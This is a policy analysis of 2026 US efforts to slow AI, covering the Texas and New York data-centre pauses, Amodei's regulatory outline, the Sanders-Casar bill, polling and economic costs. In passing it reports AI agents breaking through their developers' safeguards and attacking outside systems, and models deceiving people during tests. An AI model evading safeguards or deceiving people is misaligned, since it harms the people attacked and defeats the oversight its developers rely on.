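Many American voters want fewer giant data centres. In July 2026 New York stopped issuing permits for large data centres, and in August Texas stopped approving their connections to its power grid. These are the closest any US public authority has come to ordering an AI slowdown, but both governors acted mainly to protect electricity and water supplies.

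### Texas stops new grid connections

In November 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, called his state "the epicenter of AI development". On 3 August 2026 he wrote to the state's utility regulator and to ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas. He told them to audit every data centre waiting for a connection before they approved any more.

Abbott (2026) wrote in the letter that companies had asked for 474 gigawatts of power, more than five times the grid's record demand. About 90 percent of the requests came from data centres, and he feared they could make the grid unstable. Some companies had also ignored a survey of their water and power use; only 28 of 377 had replied, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. Abbott wanted the audit to cover tax breaks, water, noise and ownership as well, but he did not ask what kind of AI the companies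 would build.

The pause is based on this letter and on regulators' existing powers. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires sites that use 75 megawatts or more to disclose information and accept power cuts in an emergency. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke expects the regulator to ask for more authority over data centres in 2027.

ERCOT responded the same day. It stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more permission to switch on, and postponed its first group study of how much power each large project could have. Between 250 and 300 projects would have to wait several months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center construction pause will take ‘several months’*. Jacobs reports that the pause exempted projects with their own power supply and projects outside ERCOT's area, such as in El Paso. Abbott disputed the geographic exemption, saying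 the pause covered the whole state, according to The Texas Tribune.

Much of the demand was speculative. In September, ERCOT put 204 projects needing 66 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 373 projects needing 302 gigawatts from the study, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. This helps explain why many developers and power companies welcomed the audit, as New Project Media's *Texas data center pause garners industry support, but brings out behind-the-meter bulls* found. A developer with land, money and a customer would lose some months but might then face fewer rivals for power.

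On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to issue no permits to data centres until ERCOT had completed the audit. He lost his re-election bid on 3 November. Ten days later his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on the effects on communities, and by 16 November the agency was issuing permits again. ERCOT's reports were not due until 10 December, so Abbott had ended the halt before his own condition was met. One of the first permits apparently went to a $24 billion SpaceX project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

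The pause on grid connections lasted longer. As of 28 November, the National Law Review had found no public sign that ERCOT had lifted it. By 3 December, 95 percent of the projects had answered the audit, but only six of more than 400 were willing to make their answers public, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The regulator planned to discuss the findings on 17 December.

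### A new governor promises a longer pause

Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat Abbott, takes office on 19 January 2027. During her campaign she promised an immediate moratorium on new data-centre permits until the legislature passes laws to protect Texans. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that she wants companies to prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water. She would also end subsidies, require union labour and give communities a say over each project.

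AI shares fell sharply two days after the Texas governor-elect's victory, but she kept to her promise. "I hate the way they are taking advantage of Texas," she told CNN that day, according to Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says ‘Communities’ Should Decide* (2026).

It is unclear how much data-centre construction Hinojosa can stop. She has said she does not think she can halt approved projects, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. Abbott appointed the commissioners who run the utility regulator and the environmental agency, and they serve fixed terms, so they may be slower to follow her instructions than they were to follow his.

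The length of Hinojosa's moratorium would depend on the legislature, which meets in regular session only every second year, for 140 days from January. A bill by the Republican senator Charles Perry, which most of the state senate supports, would set rules on cooling, water reporting, grid connections and tax breaks from 1 September 2027. If Hinojosa waited for those rules to take effect, the moratorium would last a little over seven months. If the legislature passed nothing, she would have to choose between keeping it for years and dropping it without the protections she had promised. Lawmakers who want construction to resume therefore have a reason to pass some of those protections.

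### New York, Maine and two Texas counties

| Place | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Halt to state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more | Began in July 2026 for up to a year |
| Maine | Bill for a statewide moratorium on large data centres | Governor vetoed it in April 2026 |
| Hill County, Texas | One-year moratorium on new data centres and energy storage, passed in May 2026 | County replaced it with a checklist for developers |
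| Hood County, Texas | Proposed moratorium | Commissioners rejected it |

New York's moratorium has a clearer end than Hinojosa's. Governor Kathy Hochul told officials to write environmental standards for data centres, and her office said the ban would end when they finished, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium* (2026). Hospitals, research centres and schools are exempt. Digital Realty, a data-centre operator, warned that investment would go to other states.

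New York had relatively little to lose from pausing construction. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the halted projects at less than half as much as a single SpaceX project in Texas. AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) notes that the largest data centres had not been going to New York anyway.

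Governor Janet Mills vetoed Maine's moratorium because of a single project, AP reports. The bill would have blocked a data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed and needed the investment.

Texas counties have much weaker powers than the state. Shortly before Hood County voted on a moratorium, two Republican state lawmakers asked the attorney general to investigate any county that tried to impose one, arguing that counties had no constitutional authority to do so, according to Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Citizen Pleas for Moratorium on Data Centers*.

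### Jobs, taxes and electricity bills

The states likely to restrict data centres have about 45 percent of planned US capacity, and Texas alone has about 25 percent, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate cited by Freedom Bunker. CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race* reports that Abbott's pause had already put at risk tens of billions of dollars of planned investment in Texas and hundreds of millions in deposits that companies had paid for grid connections.

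Most data-centre jobs are in construction. Several thousand people worked on the campus in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle runs for OpenAI. Kern reports that Oracle's representatives promised 1,000 permanent jobs there, but The Texas Tribune put the number needed to run the site at about 100. A pause would therefore mainly threaten builders and the businesses that serve them. Some Abilene residents might welcome a pause, because rents there have risen by nearly 50 percent.

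Oracle's representatives also said the city would collect about $30 million a year from the project, or roughly $230 per resident, even after a tax discount. The state gains much less in sales tax because it exempts data-centre equipment. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* puts the tax breaks at more than $1 billion a year and says they could reach $3.2 billion over the next two years, without saying who made the estimate. Texas therefore loses little sales tax if a company cancels a data centre, so the pause costs the state budget less than it costs towns such as Abilene.

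Forecasters disagree about whether data centres raise other people's electricity bills. Suppose a grid costs $1,000 million a year to run and sells 100 units of power. It must charge $10 million per unit to cover its costs. If data centres buy another 20 units and add no costs, the price falls to $8.3 million. But if the grid needs new power stations and lines costing $300 million a year, the price rises to $10.8 million unless the data centres pay that extra cost.

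*Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, published by Life:Powered, a project of a conservative Texas think tank, cites an Electric Power Research Institute estimate that doubling data-centre capacity lowers household electricity prices by 3.5 percent. It also reports that Alabama Power plans to cut its rates by $160 million in 2027, or about $100 per customer, mostly because of revenue from data centres. By contrast, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas warned that data-centre growth would probably raise electricity costs in most scenarios, according to Gadget Review's *Texas Governor Pushes Data Centers to Fund Their Own Power*. The effect on bills depends largely on who pays for the new equipment. In Texas, Senate Bill 6 makes large users pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, so enforcing that law strictly may do more for Texans' bills than banning construction.

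### Voters object to the buildings more than to the AI

Hochul spoke of utility bills, water and noise when she signed her order. Hinojosa accused data centres of "guzzling up all our water", according to Gina for Texas' *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). On the day she signed the order, Hochul separately announced a new state office that would oversee the development of advanced AI and give companies a way to report serious safety incidents, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026).

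Bickerton cites an August poll in which 57 percent of Texas voters opposed a data centre in their community and 30 percent supported one. On 3 November, voters in ten states voted on 41 measures on data centres and backed restrictions or bans in most of them. CNA reports a national exit poll in which 76 percent of voters opposed a new data centre near them.

French drivers paid a carbon tax themselves and could not see what they got for it. A pause on data-centre construction, by contrast, protects nearby residents from noise and competition for water, while investors elsewhere bear most of the financial loss. Governors can therefore win votes by imposing a pause. They would have much less local support for limiting the training of AI models in existing data centres.

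The federal Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would pause construction of new data centres until legislation protects the public from AI-related dangers. According to NDTV, the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in June 2026. The bill went to committees and has not become law.

Congress would have to agree first to stop construction and then on the safeguards that would let it resume. Companies that now lobby against AI safety laws would need such a law to pass before they could build again, which would give supporters of regulation a strong bargaining position. But a weak law might be enough to end the pause.

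### Would fewer data centres slow frontier AI?

Raghuram Rajan, a former head of India's central bank, argues in Mint that a construction pause would indirectly slow the development of frontier AI. If computing power became scarce, investors would want AI companies to use more of it to serve paying customers and less to develop new models. AI services would also cost more, so employers would have less reason to replace workers. Governments would gain time to write rules.

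Rajan notes a common belief that the first company to build a fully self-improving model will pull permanently ahead. A company that believed this might instead ration its customers' access and keep its chips for research. Investors could prevent that only if the company needed their money soon. A limit on the share of computing power that goes to capability research, such as the one Larsen and Dean propose, would not depend on investors' preferences.

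A construction pause would also take years to have much effect. Texas has about 3,400 megawatts of data centres operating and another 4,700 under construction, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield cited by Life:Powered. Finishing those projects would more than double the state's capacity even if no new project got a permit, although the pause on grid connections could delay some of them. At Abilene, Oracle had delivered six of eight buildings by September, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, while the grid-connection pause was in force. If Agrawal is right that capacity under construction can support new models through 2028, a building ban would do little about the dangerous swarm that Amodei fears within 6 to 12 months.

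Developers have also found ways around the Texas pause. Latitude Media's *The grid's woes just got bigger in Texas* predicts that the pause will push many of them to generate their own power, and Chevron is building a plant that will supply a Microsoft data centre without using the grid. A site that runs only on its own gas turbines can be expensive and has no backup if a turbine fails. People nearby also have to live with a power station as well as a data centre, which may be worse for them than the project Abbott delayed.

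Other projects could move to another state or abroad. Training is easier to move than many other kinds of AI computing, because the computers don't have to be near customers. But few places can supply a gigawatt of electricity quickly, so moving would take time. If Texas delayed all its planned projects by a year and companies moved half of them elsewhere without delay, about an eighth of planned US capacity would arrive a year late. A federal moratorium would prevent moves between states, but companies could still build in other countries. The investor Ritesh Malik told NDTV that tighter American rules could draw developers and their computing power to India.

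## The US federal government: warnings, elections and AI legislation in 2026

Unlike a governor, who can delay a data centre, Congress could pass a law limiting what every American AI company does, wherever it keeps its computers. In September 2026 the heads of three of those companies said frontier development should slow down. President Trump refused to order a slowdown, and in November voters gave control of Congress to the Democrats, some of whom want to go much further than the companies do. By early December the federal government had not ordered any company to slow down.

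### The companies ask for limits

During 2026, AI agents from several leading companies broke through their developers' safeguards and attacked outside computer systems. OpenAI held back its largest training run for some weeks, and on 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises his plan. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

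Competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked the federal government for a waiver. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with the call to slow down, according to Stanciuc's *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* (2026).

Several Democrats thought the plan was too weak. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna wanted to ban self-improving AI and make companies criminally liable for what their systems do. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to withdraw its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, if the company could not guarantee that the model was safe.

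Anthropic later postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and make it more likely to behave as intended. More than 100 technical employees were due to join the dozens who had already moved to safety and security work.

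Google, meanwhile, released four models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan Freedom Bunker blog post. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rival may therefore overtake a company that slows down alone, but a law would slow them all.

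### Trump's reasons for refusing

Trump answered Amodei on 13 September, telling reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that people were warning about "things that won't happen". Nine days later, at the United Nations, he opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

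A large lead would be a reason to slow down, because the US could lose some of it and still be ahead. Trump's argument works better if the lead is small, but he can't rely on that while also saying that the lead is large. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He therefore wants to slow development and also block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that China falls further behind while American companies take more care.

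Economic growth was another reason for refusing. In February, Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, said the administration's position on AI was to "lean into it" and that it did not want overregulation to stop the construction boom. *White House economist dismisses Citrini AI risk report as 'science fiction'* (Niquette and Shirley, 2026) also reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that more investment leads to more jobs. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had been less sure in November 2025, when he said hiring might go through a quiet period because AI was making existing workers more productive.

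The growth the administration hopes for had barely appeared in the statistics by the summer. The economist Dean Baker estimated that American productivity was growing by about 1 percent a year and would have to grow by about 4 percent to produce the profits that share prices implied. Common Dreams' *Despite Trump's Demand for AI Investment* (2026) quotes his conclusion that there was "zero evidence" of an improvement. If he is right, a slowdown would do little to reduce the country's present productivity growth.

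Trump also feared in private that public alarm about AI could jolt the stock market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As vote nears, Trump’s AI gamble fuels economic uncertainty* (2026). Firms that depend on AI make up about 70 percent of the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies. Inflation was 3.7 percent and only 34 percent of Americans approved of how he was handling the economy, so he had little popularity to lose on the issue.

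Trump could face a stock market crash even if he refuses to slow AI. The Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff thinks shares could easily fall by 30 percent or more before Trump's term ends, and that this could lead to a recession which the indebted government would struggle to fight. But a president can blame the companies if shares crash because investors lose faith in AI, whereas voters will blame him for a crash that follows a slowdown he ordered.

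### The Treasury's unpublished analysis

Treasury officials had already studied what a fall in the AI market would do. In July, the news site NOTUS described a leaked draft of their report in *Treasury Has an Internal Report Warning About the Dangers of an AI Bubble* (Katz, 2026). Career analysts had concluded that many AI companies were financially sounder than the internet companies of the 1990s, but that far more of the economy now depended on them. They expected that if the AI boom ended, the crash would be less sudden than the one in the early 2000s, and growth would then slow as companies cut spending and investors lost confidence.

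Dagens' *Leaked report from US Treasury lists possible risks of AI bubble* quotes Treasury analysts' warning that "much of the financial system now rests upon AI meeting expectations" for productivity and profit. The analysts named electricity shortages and a loss of funding as possible triggers. A legal limit on stronger models could be another.

A Treasury spokesperson dismissed the draft as unvetted, and Bessent's public statements were much more optimistic. He praised technology companies for spending $750 billion on AI infrastructure and asked whether they could spend more. He also told leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies that the biggest risk was "China getting ahead of us".

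The draft shows that the administration knew a downturn could spread from AI companies to banks, chip makers and power utilities. But the analysts studied what would happen if AI earned less than investors expect, and the published accounts of their work include no estimate of lost output. A president could use the draft to understand why a slowdown might be dangerous, but not to judge whether a 90-day wait would cost $10 billion or $500 billion.

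The analysis also supports opposite policies. An official who reads it might avoid anything that could upset investors, or might decide to slow the boom before even more of the financial system depends on it.

### An accord without legal force

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess the safety of their systems. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and leaves room for later regulation, and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

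Auditors may find a fault early enough for a company to fix it, but they can't make a company delay a model. A company can also leave the accord without breaking the law. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that the public would be in danger if even one company abandoned its voluntary commitments.

Signing costs the companies very little. If each of the six hired 100 auditors at $500,000 a year, together they would pay $300 million, or 0.04 percent of the $750 billion that Bessent praised. The agreement is therefore almost no evidence of whether the president would accept an economic loss.

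### What the proposals in Congress would cost

On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for a federal law with five rules. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models, and the government could block a model that failed. Evaluators would work inside each company. A new model could not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. Companies could not increase a model's capabilities beyond set thresholds unless their safeguards improved too.

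The waiting period's effect is the easiest of these to estimate. Suppose a company's researchers work 1.5 times as fast with its newest model as with the previous one. During a 90-day wait, they would do 90 days' work at the old speed instead of the equivalent of 135. They would need 30 days at the new speed to make up the difference, so the next model would arrive a month late. If the newest model made them three times as fast, the delay would be 60 days.

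In the first case, a company that now produces a new model every six months would take seven months. After three years it would have finished five models instead of six. If AI would otherwise have raised economic growth by one percentage point a year, and this benefit fell in proportion to the speed of development, output after three years would be about 0.4 percent lower than without the rule. That is less than a quarter of the US loss in the IMF's harsher AI scenario. If a life is valued at $10 million, a 0.4 percent loss lasting one year would be worthwhile if it cut everyone's risk of death by about 1 in 29,000.

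Unless China slowed too, the delay would also use up five months of a lead that Amodei estimates at 6 to 12 months. That is why he wants stricter export controls, which would reduce American chip and equipment makers' sales in China.

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Even if an AI could design its successor instantly, a company that had to wait 60 to 90 days each time could produce only about four to six generations a year. That would prevent the fastest kind of runaway but leave development a lot of room to speed up. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety group CivAI says that nothing in the outline would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams (2026). The AI Futures Project's example of a similar rule had a nine-month lag.

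The cost of letting regulators block models is much harder to estimate. If they approved nearly every model, companies would lose only the time spent on testing. If they blocked a model that had cost $10 billion to train, its developer would have to repair it or write off the money, and lenders might charge rival companies more for their next loans. Nobody can estimate this loss without knowing where Congress would set the thresholds and how strictly an agency would apply them.

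OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules in September. Common Dreams judges OpenAI's proposals to be less detailed than Amodei's, with fewer explicit limits. The cost of any limit on capabilities would depend on where Congress set it. A limit far above the capabilities of today's models would cost companies nothing until their models came near it, although share prices might fall sooner.

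The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would cost far more. It would halt the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

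The cost of the pause depends on how quickly the department could write its rules. Japan's new nuclear regulator took ten months to put stricter standards into force, and much longer to approve individual plants. If the American pause lasted a year and reduced growth by one percentage point, output afterwards would be about 1 percent lower than it would have been without the pause. The loss would be smaller if businesses kept finding uses for existing models.

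Shareholders would lose more. In McCluskey's model, a two-year pause leads to lasting restrictions, and American share prices immediately fall by more than a quarter. The Sanders-Casar pause might be shorter, but a permanent ban would eliminate profits that are only delayed or reduced in his model. Investors who never expected superintelligence would lose nothing from the ban itself.

The bill might also restrict products that people already use. Casar says it would not pause all AI, but the ban covers systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans or change their own functions. Researchers have seen existing models deceive people during tests. If officials applied the ban literally, companies might have to withdraw models they now sell and lose current revenue.

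| Measure | What companies would have to stop | When they could resume | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing | Does not apply | Auditors' pay |
| Amodei's outline | Use of each new model in AI research, and any training or release that the government blocks | After 60 to 90 days, or when safeguards meet the threshold | Small for the wait; unknown for blocked models |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Development of the most advanced AI | When a new department has issued safety rules; never for superintelligence | About 1 percent of output for a one-year pause, plus a large fall in share prices |

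After a committee approves a bill, the Congressional Budget Office normally estimates its cost to the federal budget, but it seldom estimates the effect on share prices or national output. Legislators who wanted a better estimate of the economic loss they were accepting would have to ask for a separate study.

### Would the rules protect the biggest companies?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says Amodei's plan would let the leading companies write rules that only they could afford to follow. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that they would "close the club" behind them. He also thinks the plan relies too much on the regulator, since Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

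Anthropic had dealt with part of this objection in June, in an earlier framework for regulation. The framework's rules would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would be exempt.

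The thresholds in the June framework would spare small firms but burden those that grow fast enough to challenge the leaders. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 10 percent of the revenue of a company that had just reached $500 million a year, but only 0.1 percent for a company with $50 billion.

A waiting period would most disadvantage the company whose newest model is the most useful for research, which is usually a leader. Companies below the thresholds would not have to wait. A complete pause would do more to protect incumbents, because they could keep selling the best existing models while nobody was allowed to build a better one.

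Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence for suspicion. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI liked Amodei's essay, but said that the only federal bill the company had supported was a draft written by the industry in October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and prevented the government from blocking a dangerous model unless it threatened imminent catastrophe. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had said that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework. Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public in November, so it had a financial reason to prefer mild and predictable rules.

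As a test, Bullock proposed that someone write the bill Amodei's essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill. Amodei has promised to make such a law one of his priorities. It would let states set stricter rules and keep companies liable for harm even if they comply with it.

Two researchers at the AI Futures Project, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, have a different worry about Amodei's plan. Nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so they fear that regulators would approve unsafe models and companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is a strong argument against relying on tests alone, since regulators misjudged even the 737 MAX. It is a weaker argument against a fixed waiting period, which slows a company down even when testers find nothing.

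### Polls that name a cost and polls that do not

CityNews cites an AP-NORC poll from September 2026 in which 64 percent of Americans said that AI had been developing "too fast". They could say this without choosing a law or accepting a loss. When the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, asked about superhuman AI in 2025, 64 percent also thought that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The question offered a great benefit without mentioning any loss.

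Gallup surveyed Americans about AI in the spring of 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technology and security. People had to choose between keeping government rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, including large majorities in both parties, and 9 percent chose speed.

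| Poll | What people were asked about | Result | Cost named |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | The speed of AI development | 64 percent said "too fast" | None |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Superhuman AI | 64 percent opposed it until proven safe, or altogether | None |
| Gallup, 2025 | Safety rules or faster development | 80 percent chose rules, 9 percent speed | Slower AI development |

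The Gallup result is the best evidence of public support for a slowdown, because the question included something that people would give up. But many Americans do not see slower AI as a loss, and some would welcome it because they fear for their jobs. None of these questions mentions smaller pensions, higher unemployment or a recession.

Support for a policy can fall quickly when a poll question mentions its cost. In a 2018 poll about climate change by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago, 57 percent of Americans were willing to pay an extra $1 a month on their electricity bills. At $10 a month, 68 percent were opposed. If a pollster asked people whether they would accept a 10 percent fall in their retirement savings to slow AI, support would probably be well below 80 percent.

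Voters also tend to give politicians little credit for preventing a disaster. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in American counties at presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It found that the president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but not where it had spent more on preparing for disasters. Yet it estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

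A president who thinks only about the next election therefore has an incentive to spend too little on levees and hand out relief after the flood instead. Slowing AI is also preparation, but it brings even less political reward because voters can't see it prevent a disaster the way they can see a levee hold back water.

The comparison is imperfect because people who received no preparedness money may not have noticed the policy, whereas everyone would hear about an AI slowdown. Many voters already worry about AI, and a politician could win their support by promising to restrain it, but they might stop rewarding restraint once it cost money. The Los Angeles Times, citing Axios, reports that leading AI companies are rehearsing for an AI crisis within the next year. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that if one happened, voters would reward the government mainly for its response.

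### What Democrats can and cannot do from January

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November. Scripps News' *What’s really behind Wall Street’s post-election whiplash* reports that share prices rose the next day. When technology shares fell sharply a day later on fears of AI restrictions, Trump told Americans that their retirement savings had dropped and they had only themselves to blame. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Blames Democratic Win For $3T Stock Market Rout* quotes him putting the one-day loss at $3 trillion. Democrats can expect him to repeat this argument whenever a bill to slow AI makes progress.

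The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Democrats will choose the committee chairs, decide which bills get a vote, and be able to subpoena documents from companies and officials. They could demand the Treasury's analysis and ask for an estimate of what a slowdown would cost. Senators can also delay Trump's nominees to obtain a safety measure. Mary Landrieu used this tactic in 2010, when she blocked a nominee to get a safety measure lifted.

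Passing a law is much harder. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. Trump can then veto the bill, and Congress can override him only with a two-thirds majority in both chambers, which Democrats do not have. They could attach AI rules to a defence or spending bill that the president needs, but he could still refuse to sign it, and they would share the blame if parts of the government shut down.

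A law would also depend on Trump to enforce it. He would choose the head of any agency that could block models, and that person could approve every one. The Sanders-Casar bill would end the pause once the new department issued rules, so a president who opposed the pause could have the department issue weak rules quickly. Amodei's waiting period would leave less to the president if Congress set it at 60 or 90 days in the law. A company's liability for harm would not depend on the president, since victims could sue.

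Congress can't make Trump negotiate limits with China, because the president controls foreign negotiations. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on a ban.

Democrats can protect stricter state laws without Trump's help by refusing to pass a federal law that overrides them. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. As more states act, companies have more reason to accept federal safety rules in exchange for a single national standard. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress partly for this reason.

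The Democrats do not agree on what to ask for in such a deal. CityNews reports no consensus on the main ideas for a law or on whether federal rules should override state ones. The leading proposals include safety standards, independent evaluations and mandatory incident reports, and some lawmakers want companies to keep a "kill switch" for their systems. These would cost much less than a pause. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests fitting them to the legislative framework the White House issued in March, which covers child protection, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. Trump might sign a law limited to those subjects, but it would not slow frontier AI.

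Some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI development. In early December a new group called Irreplaceable began campaigning for a halt to all frontier AI development, modelling its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, expects Republican resistance to "break dramatically" as more voters demand action. Overriding a veto would require dozens of Republicans in the House and many in the Senate to vote against their own president.
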